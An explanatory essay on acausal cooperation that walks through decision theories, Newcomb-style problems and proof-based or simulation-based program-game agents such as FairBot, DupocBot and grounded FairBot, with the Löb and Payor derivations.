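# Predicting other agents without simulating them, and what simulation adds to acausal cooperation

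## What acausal cooperation requires agents to know about each other

Acausal cooperation, or acausal trade, is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate with or affect each other, where each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, and grew out of a game theory puzzle in which two players choose once, in isolation, and both end up worse off because each did the sensible thing. Joshua Fox (2012) described the idea in *Acausal trade*, an article for the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The wiki still carries an edited version, *Acausal Trade*. The mathematician Andrew Critch (2023), in *acausal normalcy*, later started a dispute over how such agents would predict one another, particularly whether they would bother to simulate each other.

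### A Prisoner's Dilemma without contact

Suppose two civilisations, A and B, are too far apart ever to exchange signals. A wants there to be more forests anywhere in the universe, and B wants there to be more music anywhere in the universe. A has a great deal of idle computing hardware on which it could easily compose and perform music, and B has fertile planets it does not need. If A makes music and B plants forests, both get more of what they want than if each used its resources for its own goal. Neither will ever see the result or learn whether the other did its part.

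In this setting, an agent cooperates by making what the other side wants and defects by keeping the resources. The table below shows the payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. Yet if both defect they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so most of the reasons to cooperate in ordinary life are missing. There is no second round in which to retaliate, no reputation to protect and no court to enforce a deal.

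Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Let *p* be the probability that B cooperates. A cannot affect B, so A's choice does not change *p*. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, for every value of *p*. A CDT agent therefore defects even when it is certain that B will cooperate, which is when the advantage of defecting is largest.

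Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn it had performed. An EDT agent can assign a different *p* to each of its two options, because its own choice may be evidence about B's. Suppose B makes the same choice as A with probability *r*. A then expects 3*r* if it cooperates and *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*, if it defects, so cooperation is better whenever *r* is above 5/7, about 71%. At 90%, A expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. At 50%, A's choice carries no information about B's, and defection is better by 3 to 1.5.

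Functional decision theory (FDT) can also recommend cooperation, but by a different argument. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) has the agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If A and B both run that function, the only two cases to compare are that it returns "cooperate" for both and each gets 3, or it returns "defect" for both and each gets 1. Neither agent has to influence the other, just as two calculators can both give 12 for 7 + 5 without being connected.

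EDT and FDT differ on which correlations count as reasons to act. The standard test case is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, an EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because no output of its decision function affects who has the lesion, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this in FDT's favor. Defenders of EDT have long replied that an agent who has already noticed the craving learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. If A's and B's choices agree only because their species evolved under similar conditions and inherited similar temperaments, an EDT agent may take that as a reason to cooperate. An FDT agent would need to know whether A and B decide in the same way, or whether one's choice depends on a prediction of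 the other's.

### Newcomb's problem and the accuracy of a prediction

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969, isolates the role of prediction. A predictor with a good record sets out two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and leaves. A player then takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

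A CDT player takes both boxes, because the $1,000,000 is either there or not and taking both adds $1,000 either way. An EDT player's choice depends on how often the predictor is right. If it is right with probability *r* about either kind of player, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*r* on average and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *r*). These are equal at *r* = 0.5005, so one box is the better choice even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, whereas the forests-and-music case needed 71%. The threshold depends on the size of the temptation relative to the prize.

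This arithmetic doesn't depend on the predictor's method. The predictor might have run a perfect copy of the player's brain, or read a psychological profile, or be the player's twin and have asked itself what it would do. The method is also irrelevant in Parfit's hitchhiker, another problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her once they arrive, when he will no longer have any selfish reason to. She can judge him only by his face and manner, but if she reads people well, she will leave behind a man who would not pay.

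A predictor can be accurate overall even if its predictions do not depend on what each player will do. Suppose that 95 players in 100 take only the opaque box, and that a predictor with only this statistic to go on fills the opaque box every time. It is right 95% of the time, yet a player who takes both boxes always gets $1,001,000. The formula above assumed that the predictor is equally accurate for both kinds of player, but this one is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. A prediction gives an agent a reason to cooperate only to the extent that the prediction would have been different if the agent had been going to act differently.

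### What there is to find out

In Newcomb's problem, the player learns all the relevant facts from the problem statement, but A has to work out for itself whether there is anyone to cooperate with, what they want, how they make decisions, and whether their cooperation depends on A's.

Cooperation is worthwhile for A only if B is likely enough to exist. If there is no B, music that A makes for B's sake is wasted, and A gets the same payoffs as if B had defected, which are 0 for cooperating and 1 for keeping its resources. Let *e* be the probability that B exists. Even if an existing B would be certain to match A's choice, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*e*, against 1 for keeping the resources, so *e* must be above one third. If an existing B would match only 90% of the time, *e* must be above about 43%. Those are high probabilities to assign to one particular civilisation that nobody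 has observed. *Acausal Trade* avoids this difficulty by having an agent consider the whole distribution of agents that might exist and weight its favours by how probable each one is. There are some general grounds for estimating such probabilities. Humans know that other humans exist with similar goals and problems, without having met them, and a very intelligent agent might infer that others like it exist because intelligence is useful for almost any goal.

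Each agent also needs to know what the other values. The wiki article *Acausal Trade* gives a simple example with two utility functions, T and S, and two resources, time and space. T rises mostly with time and S mostly with space, but an algorithm pursuing either one may run in a universe rich in the wrong resource. T's algorithm can achieve little for T in a space-rich universe, but it could run S's algorithm there and achieve a great deal for S. If S's algorithm would do the same for T in a time-rich universe, both T and S end up higher. The example assumes unlimited computing power and exactly two things worth having. *Acausal Trade* acknowledges that with a realistic mix of wants and resources, an agent may be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing and trading. The parties also have to be close enough in power for the weaker one to have something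 worth offering.

All this assumes that agents care about what happens in places they can never reach. The article argues that people already do, citing their distress at the suffering of the long dead and at the loss of an artefact that may never have existed. A commenter on Critch's post was not persuaded, and asked how much of this caring is left after subtracting indirect benefits and social signalling. The doubt is fair, and the examples do little to answer it, since being upset takes much less effort than planting forests for strangers. If the doubt is right, the reasoning about cooperation still holds, but fewer agents have a use for it.

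A needs to know what B would do if A were going to cooperate and what B would do if A were not, because B's way of deciding determines what A's choice can be evidence of. If B always cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so A should defect. If B always defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so A should defect again. In both cases A can predict B perfectly, but the prediction gives A no reason to cooperate. A faces a choice between 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting only when B cooperates if and only if it expects A to cooperate.

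To cooperate with A without being open to exploitation, B must be able to predict A's last-minute changes of mind as well as A's general disposition. Otherwise, A could let B commit itself and then back out, a possibility that people new to acausal cooperation often raise as an objection. If B predicts A well enough to foresee the backing out, B will not cooperate in the first place.

### Three routes, and a regress

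Simulation means predicting an agent by running its decision procedure, or a close copy of it, and observing the output. Abstract modelling means predicting the agent from general facts, statistics or proofs about it, without running it. Relying on similarity means taking one's own decision as a guide to the decision of another agent that reasons the same way. Real agents would presumably mix these methods. *Acausal Trade* gives a slightly different list, which includes knowing the other agent's mental architecture or source code. Code can be used for all three methods, since an agent that has another's code can run it, prove something about it, or notice that it matches its own.

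Similarity is the oldest of these ideas in the literature on cooperation and by far the easiest to use. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called this approach superrationality, illustrated it with a game for twenty players who do not know each other's identities. If exactly one of them asks for a billion dollars, that player gets it. If nobody asks, or more than one does, nobody gets anything. A player who reasons "I should ask" must expect the other nineteen to have reasoned the same way, and "I should leave it to someone else" fails for the same reason. The players can instead all adopt the same lottery, each asking with probability 1/20. That gives a 38% chance that exactly one of them asks, the highest that any shared probability can achieve. Each player works out what to do on the understanding that the others are doing the same, without modelling any of them. Evidential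 cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a proposal for cooperating with distant agents because one's own choice is evidence about theirs, applies the same approach to a whole universe. The approach works only between similar agents, and a civilisation cannot confirm by introspection that another agent resembles it.

An agent could use simulation to predict agents that are nothing like itself, but the method can fail when both sides use it. Suppose A's rule is to simulate B and do whatever B does, and B's rule is to simulate A and do whatever A does. A's simulation of B then has to contain a simulation of A, which has to contain a simulation of B, and so on without end. Faster computers do not help. Each agent has to run the other to completion, so each computation would have to take longer than the other. No two finite running times satisfy both conditions, so neither agent ever reaches a decision.

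The infinite regress arises only if both agents simulate each other and nothing stops the nested simulations. Newcomb's predictor can safely run a copy of the player as long as the player is not also running the predictor. When both agents do simulate each other, a grounding rule can end the regress, for example by having an agent act without simulating on a small fraction of occasions. A less discussed weakness of simulation is that one run of B shows A only what B does, and A wants to know whether B would have acted differently if A had been different. To find out, A must run B again with a changed A inside B's model of the world, or inspect how B arrived at its answer, which is already a step towards abstract modelling.

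Abstract modelling can also be circular, because A's conclusion about B may have to include B's conclusion about A. Unlike a simulation, though, an argument can refer to another argument without carrying it out, as a person can reason about a very long calculation without doing it. How much this helps an agent is one of the main points in dispute.

### Program games

Civilisations in distant parts of the universe are hard to prove theorems about, so formal work models them with program games. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

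Players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate without repetition or enforcement if they submit programs that read each other's code. Suppose A submits a program that cooperates if B's program is identical to it, character for character, and defects otherwise. If B submits the same text, both get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because no program earns more than 1 against one that always defects, so access to code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. A's program is also brittle, because it would defect against a copy of itself that had an extra blank line.

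That program is the most literal version of the similarity route. A less strict program could run the opponent's code and respond to the output, or search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. All three routes therefore have exact counterparts in program games, where much of the debate over their merits takes place.

In the model, each player has the other's complete code, knows that this code will actually run, and knows the payoffs and that there is an opponent. A and B have none of this and would have to guess at each other's decision procedures from whatever they can infer about minds in general. A theorem about program games can show what agents could achieve with full knowledge of each other, but not how they would get that knowledge. Lacking the code may also hinder simulation more than argument. A simulator needs the entire procedure, or a good enough reconstruction, before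 it can run anything, whereas an argument may need only one fact about the procedure, such as that it rewards conditional cooperators.

### The dispute over simulation

Critch considered the story in which A and B bargain through nested simulations of each other, and argued that they could reach agreement more efficiently through written arguments and proofs, which take far less computation. A reader of his post asked whether he meant that extra simulation is never worth the computation, and doubted that this was true. Each method probably has diminishing returns, the reader argued, so an agent would use several and run some simulations even if most of its information came from elsewhere. Simulation may also have a use that proof lacks, because a CDT agent that thinks it might be the simulated copy has a causal reason to behave well, though how much this matters is unclear. Both writers could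 be right, since simulation could be an inefficient way to get most of the information and still be worth using for the remainder. The discussion of *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* gives simulation a central role, with civilisations rewarding those they simulate for treating their own simulations well. One commenter on Critch's post compared distant civilisations to human societies, whose rough behaviour people predict with notions like "government" and "economy" without simulating every citizen, and expected similar shortcuts to provide a fair share of what full simulation would. Another thought such regularities unlikely to hold across arbitrary partners, and suspected that in general only a perfectly accurate simulation would secure the benefits of trade.

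## The case for proof and argument instead of simulation

Critch objects that simulation leads to a regress, because each agent's computation would have to contain the whole of the other's. An argument about B only has to contain a name for B's argument. A twenty-line proof can refer to another proof, or to itself, in a few symbols, much as a library catalogue can include an entry for itself. A and B could therefore each write a finite, self-validating argument about the other, which is why Critch claims that argument takes less computation than simulation.

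The argument for proof applies even where simulation causes no regress. Suppose a program counts to a trillion and then cooperates, regardless of its opponent. Running it takes a trillion steps, but a proof that the counting has no effect on the output might take a page. An agent also loses nothing in principle by relying on proofs, because a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Finding the short proof is a separate problem, and it turns out to take a large part of the effort.

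### From exact copies to FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. CliqueBot is unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. But two CliqueBots written in different programming languages defect against each other, although both programmers would have preferred cooperation. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs to list, and those programs would have to accept CliqueBot in return. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such agents to a war between incompatible cliques.

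Crude text checks have some use. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalled a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between open-source programs. Many entrants cooperated if they found a particular string in the opponent's code that was supposed to mean "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubted that this quite makes sense on reflection. A program can contain the string and defect anyway. He still thought such hacks were better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation. They don't help civilisations that never see each other's text.

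A better agent would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's program is written. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can both be coded as numbers, so PA can be used to reason about them. The notation ⊢ P means that PA proves P, while □P is the sentence in arithmetic expressing that such a proof exists. Unlike ⊢ P, which is a claim about PA, □P can be used inside a PA proof.

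FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA proves only true things, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. It isn't obvious what FairBot does against another FairBot, because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with the code. Löb's theorem settles which occurs. It states that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P.

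Let F be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and G the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation as follows.

1. ⊢ □G → F and ⊢ □F → G. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. PA can verify this by reading the code.
2. ⊢ (□F ∧ □G) → (F ∧ G). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. ⊢ □(F ∧ G) → (□F ∧ □G). A proof that both cooperate is also a proof that each one does.
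4. ⊢ □(F ∧ G) → (F ∧ G). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. ⊢ F ∧ G. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So a proof of mutual cooperation exists, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate without running each other. They can also be written in different programming languages, because the derivation uses only what the two programs do.

All the self-reference is in Löb's theorem, and its standard proof shows how a finite argument can refer to itself. The proof refers to a sentence by its name, "L", where a simulation would need another complete copy of the reasoning. Logicians can construct a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then P". PA also proves that L is provable, since it can check the proof. So PA proves P. PA can carry out this reasoning internally, which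 gives ⊢ □L → □P. Together with the theorem's assumption that ⊢ □P → P, this gives ⊢ □L → P. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, PA proves L. It follows that PA proves □L, and therefore P.

FairBot has a weakness too. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could safely have defected and got 5. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds proofs that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second condition tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on who it is playing. A needs to know this about B but can't learn it from a single simulation of B. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against CooperateBot.

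PrudentBot must search for its second proof in a stronger system, PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. A proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot must show that FairBot's own proof search fails, and PA cannot prove that a sentence is unprovable without proving its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

### Payor's lemma

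Critch also pointed to a shorter route. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a 2023 LessWrong post, derives group cooperation from a lemma by James Payor that needs only two rules about provability. Necessitation allows the step from ⊢ p to ⊢ □p, so if p has a proof, there is also a proof that p is provable. Distributivity allows the step from □(p → q) to □p → □q, so if p → q and p are both provable, q is too.

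Payor's lemma states that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The proof takes six lines.

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). This is a tautology, since if x is true then any conditional ending in x is true.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). This follows from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x). This follows from line 4 by necessitation.
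6. ⊢ x. This follows from lines 5 and 3.

To apply the lemma, let E be the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates". Each agent follows the rule "cooperate if it is provable that, if E is provable, then E". If □(□E → E) holds, every agent's condition is met and everyone cooperates, so ⊢ □(□E → E) → E. This is line 3 with E in place of x, so the lemma gives ⊢ E. The agents can use different proof systems, as long as "provable" here means provable in all of them.

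A FairBot needs a proof that the other agent will cooperate. An agent following Payor's rule needs a proof of something weaker, that the group would cooperate if there were a proof that it would. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a 2025 post, says that the first approach makes belief in a good outcome bring it about, while the second makes trust in that belief bring it about. The 2023 post says the proof for Payor's rule takes six lines, about a third of the roughly eighteen needed for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. It is shorter partly because E already has the self-referring structure that the proof needs, so there is no need to construct the special sentence L.

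According to the LessWrong wiki, *Payor's Lemma* is also of interest because it may extend to probabilities in a way that Löb's theorem does not. Agents that are uncertain about each other would need an extension of this kind.

An agent following this rule would cooperate for no good reason if it could prove that E is unprovable. A conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so the agent would thereby have proved □E → E. A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* asked whether this was a feature or a bug. It does no harm when proofs can be any length, since a consistent PA never proves that anything is unprovable. The problem returns when length is limited, because a long enough proof can establish that E has no *short* proof by ruling out the short proofs one at a time. An agent that searched among long proofs for "if E has a short proof, then E" could therefore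 find one when facing DefectBot, and cooperate. Anyone designing a bounded version has to account for this when choosing its two length limits. The versions proposed in the comments are sketches.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above may never reach a decision, because against DefectBot it searches forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, therefore study two agents that stop after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. DUPOC, or DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), is FairBot with this limit on its search. CUPOD, or CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"), has the same limit but cooperates by default.

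The limit *k* can change the outcome. With *k* = 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. With *k* = 1,000,000,000, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects. For every *k*, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. CupodBot also never exploits an opponent, because it defects only if it finds a proof that the opponent defects.

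Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if *k*, their limit on proof length in characters, is large enough. Critch showed this in 2019 with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. The theorem avoids an apparent regress in which each bot needs a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, which would not fit in *k* characters. Let P(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof of length at most *k*". Suppose the system proves that □ₖP(*k*) → P(*k*) for every *k* above some number. Then P(*k*) has a proof of length at most *k* for every *k* above some threshold. If P(*k*) is "DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with itself", the supposition follows from DupocBot's code, so the theorem applies.

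The argument fits within the limit because it only has to mention *k*, and even a trillion can be written in 13 digits. The proof therefore grows far more slowly than the limit. This requires a proof system that can write large numbers compactly and check its own proofs efficiently. Critch assumed that checking a proof of length *n* inside the system takes another proof of length proportional to *n*. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theorem for one specific system. Their bound is a polynomial of degree 16, which is much worse than proportional but still good enough, because the argument applies it only to proofs far shorter than *k*.

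Nobody has worked out how large *k* must be. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests that mathematicians start by tabulating the smallest *k* at which two specific agents cooperate in a weak proof system. The theorem guarantees that some limit is enough for cooperation, but until someone finds such numbers, we won't know whether any physical agent has the resources to reach it.

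Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as cooperation, as CupodBot shows. If there is a short enough proof that CupodBot defects against itself, CupodBot finds the proof and defects. This again has the form □ₖP → P, but now P is "CupodBot defects against itself", so for large *k* two CupodBots defect. They get 1 each, even though they cooperate by default, while two agents that defect by default get 3 each because they find a proof of cooperation.

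### The machine-checked results

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand. Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings of 12 programs, including each program against itself. The table gives the outcomes for DupocBot and CupodBot when *k* is large, listing the left-hand program's action first.

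| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | cooperate, cooperate | defect, defect | cooperate, cooperate | defect, cooperate |
| CupodBot | cooperate, cooperate | defect, defect | cooperate, defect | defect, defect |

Critch, Dennis and Russell left the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot as an open problem. Löb's theorem doesn't obviously help, because neither program's action is a self-fulfilling prophecy in the same way. Duclaux and colleagues later solved the problem with a symmetry argument.

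CupodBot's code is DupocBot's code with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Their proof system treats the two actions alike. It has a constant for each action and an axiom that one constant equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the constants everywhere in a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. So if the actions are exchanged in both players' code, every search succeeds or fails as before, and each player does the opposite of what it did.

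Exchanging cooperation and defection turns DupocBot against CupodBot into CupodBot against DupocBot, which is the same match with the players listed in the opposite order. If both cooperated in the original match, both would defect in the new one, which is impossible because it is the same match. Mutual defection is impossible for the same reason. The two must therefore act differently, and since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds at every *k*, though the proof covers only systems with this exact symmetry. In the forests-and-music game, DupocBot would get 5 and CupodBot nothing.

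The formalisation also revealed an error. Critch, Dennis and Russell had described an agent called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but for large *k* it defects against everyone. A proof that DIMCID defects would also trivially prove that if it cooperated, the opponent would defect, because the "if" part would be false. Finding such a proof would make DIMCID defect, so by Löb's theorem it defects whatever the opponent is like. Three specialists had misjudged a one-line rule, so it seems optimistic to expect distant civilisations to find it obvious which outcomes self-validating arguments lead to.

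Proof-based agents do well in the small populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated. They took eight programs, including the four in the table, and let the more successful ones become more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. In some, only DupocBot survived, and in most it coexisted with programs that cooperate more readily. DupocBot was also the only program with a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium. The result depends somewhat on the choice of programs, since 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation with a library of ten.

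### What the proofs require

A short proof is easy to write down and check, but DupocBot first has to find it. Critch, Dennis and Russell define the agent as trying every string in alphabetical order. With 50 symbols there are about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 characters, so no physical computer could finish the search. Duclaux and colleagues therefore never ran the searches, and instead proved what the programs would do if someone ran them.

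This weakens the efficiency claim, and Oesterheld has argued that mutual simulation with a grounding rule takes less computation than proving things about the opponent. Critch and colleagues reply that a proof-seeking agent can try the most promising hypotheses first, especially those that close a loop of mutual prediction. That seems right for familiar opponents. Someone who knows Löb's theorem can write down the five-line FairBot argument without trying anything else. It is unclear how well this search order works against an opponent of an unexpected form.

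Some opponents' cooperation is also easy to observe but hard to prove. CupodTrollBot, one of the programs in the Lean library, searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It finds no such proof against DupocBot, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most *k* characters that a search through all proofs of at most *k* characters comes up empty. Whether such a proof exists depends on an open problem about how long a system's proof of its own limited consistency must be. If there is no such proof, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it. Running CupodTrollBot would show that it cooperates, and would take about as much computation as one more search like DupocBot's. This would cause no regress, because CupodTrollBot doesn't simulate other programs.

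The same open problem affects PrudentBot once its proofs have a length limit. Whether two bounded PrudentBots cooperate or defect depends on the answer to that problem. PrudentBot therefore best matches what A wants to know about B, but its bounded behaviour is the least certain.

DupocBot treats an opponent it can't prove anything about as a defector. Critch and colleagues see a benefit in this, since it gives the designers of other agents a reason to make them cooperative and easy to verify. The incentive works on a designer who expects their agent to meet agents like DupocBot and can show them its code. A civilisation shaped by evolution and politics has no designer to respond to the incentive, and there is little reason to think a short proof could derive its conduct from its description.

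The agents' proof systems also need to be suitably related. Two FairBots can use different systems, even ones that contradict each other, as long as both accept the theorems of some common core that can carry out the Löb argument. PrudentBot is a little more demanding, since its second system has to be stronger than its first. How much stronger doesn't matter for its cooperation with itself, and a much stronger one lets it cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. *Comparing Payor & Löb* nevertheless considers sensitivity to the strength of the proof systems a defect of Löb-based cooperation. An agent confident that two systems are both sound shouldn't much care which one it reasons in, yet the choice can determine whether it cooperates.

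None of these programs refers to payoffs, either. DupocBot would act the same way if mutual cooperation were worthless. A civilisation deciding whether to plant forests for B must first work out what B values and what counts as cooperating, whereas in a program game the designer settles both questions before the game begins.

The largest requirement is in line 1 of the FairBot derivation, which derives a statement in PA from the code of both agents. The later lines need only logic. To extend the result to civilisations, Critch needs a substitute for the code. Without any contact, two civilisations would each have to learn that the other acts on a rule like "cooperate if there is a good argument that we both will", and they would have to agree on what makes an argument good.

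He doesn't supply it. In his post, he cites the bounded Löb theorem and Payor's lemma to show that a self-validating argument can be finite, and offers moral philosophy as a human activity that very approximately resembles writing one. His paper with Dennis and Russell stays closer to the theorems. It discusses institutions, such as companies, that can read each other's bylaws, but it assumes that each institution's true operating procedures are fully visible. It only conjectures that the results could be put in a form that is easier to apply to human institutions.

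The gap comes partly from missing information and partly from logic. Suppose "provable" becomes "at least 90% likely", which is about the best a civilisation could hope for. If p is 90% likely and "if p then q" is 90% likely, q may be only 80% likely, so distributivity, which both derivations use, fails. A probabilistic version of Payor's lemma might repair this step, but A would still need grounds for its 90% estimate. Duclaux and colleagues found that programs that require certainty before cooperating need complete transparency to reach full cooperation.

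The lack of code is at least as big a problem for simulation, so Critch may still be right that argument takes fewer resources, even between civilisations. But civilisations would have only informal arguments about what kinds of agents exist and how they tend to behave, and the theorems about FairBot don't show how reliable those arguments are.

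## The case that mutual simulation can be made to work

Critch's argument against simulation relies on the regress, and a program can end the regress with one extra line of code. In *Robust program equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld (2018) proposed ε-grounded FairBot (grounded FairBot for short), which cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. The rest of the time, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the resulting action. On this view, the regress is an engineering problem, and the programmer's choice of ε determines how long the computation usually runs and how much a defector can exploit the program.

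### One match, call by call

Suppose A and B both submit grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05. Each time the program runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates at once if the number is below 0.05. A's program draws 0.62, so it runs B's program. The simulated B draws 0.31, so it runs A's program. This simulated A draws 0.02 and cooperates without running B's program. The simulated B copies that action, and the real A copies the simulated B, so A cooperates after three program calls.

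B's real program runs its own chain of calls, with different random numbers and probably a different length. This chain also results in cooperation, because the last call in any such chain cooperates and the earlier calls just pass that action back.

Each call has probability ε of being the last, so a chain has 1/ε calls on average, counting the real one. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 calls, and only about 0.6% of chains have more than 100. Chains have no maximum length, but the probability that a chain never ends is zero.

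Oesterheld compares Grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grounded FairBot does the same within a single round. The call that cooperates without simulating corresponds to the first round, and each simulation to a later one.

### Why defecting against it doesn't pay

An opponent that always cooperates with grounded FairBot gets 3. Against an opponent that always defects, grounded FairBot cooperates only when it skips the simulation, which happens with probability ε. The defector gets 5 in that case and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. This average is at most 3 when ε is at most 1/2, and it is 1.2 when ε = 0.05.

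An opponent can do better by defecting only some of the time. It receives the same input whether it is the real player or a simulated one, so it can't choose to cooperate only in simulations. But its random choices in the simulation are independent of its random choice in the real game, so it may defect in the real game after cooperating in the simulation. Let *q* be the probability that it cooperates. Grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability *c* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and the opponent's expected payoff is 1 + 4*c* − *q* − *qc*. As *q* approaches 1, the slope of this payoff approaches 1 − 3ε. Because the payoff curve bends downwards, full cooperation is the opponent's best policy exactly when 1 − 3ε is at least zero, which requires ε to be at most 1/3.

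With ε at 0.4, for example, an opponent earns 3 by always cooperating and 2.6 by always defecting, but about 3.02 by cooperating five times in six.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a looser limit of 2/3 because, in its game, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5. Defecting therefore gains a player exactly 1, whether the other player cooperates or defects.

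Grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable, unlike the FairBot of Barasz and colleagues. Against DefectBot it gets 0.95 on average at ε = 0.05, whereas defecting would have got it 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain longer. When ε is at its limit of 1/3, the chain averages only three calls, but DefectBot gets 2.33 on average and grounded FairBot gets 0.67.

Like FairBot, it passes up the chance to exploit CooperateBot. On AXRP, Oesterheld said he wasn't sure how bad this is. Suppose B's designer picks at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third checks how its opponent treats the second, and so on. If A's program faces CooperateBot, it may be inside a test run by another program on the list, in which case it would lose B's cooperation by defecting. A therefore has a reason to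 cooperate with CooperateBot if a strategist wrote it. Filan objected that an agent's surroundings contain far more things like his water bottle than strategically designed opponents, and Oesterheld agreed that nobody has much reason to simulate how an agent treats a water bottle.

### Three players

The same trick works for two-player games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. A programmer can start with any strategy for a repeated game that reacts only to the opponent's last move, and write a program based on it. The program plays the strategy's opening move with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent once and responds to the simulated move as the strategy would. The program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

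It can't handle a strategy that needs to know more than the opponent's last move. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent has defected once and then defects forever, needs the whole history. To reconstruct that history, the program would have to run several simulations, and the number of calls would become unmanageable.

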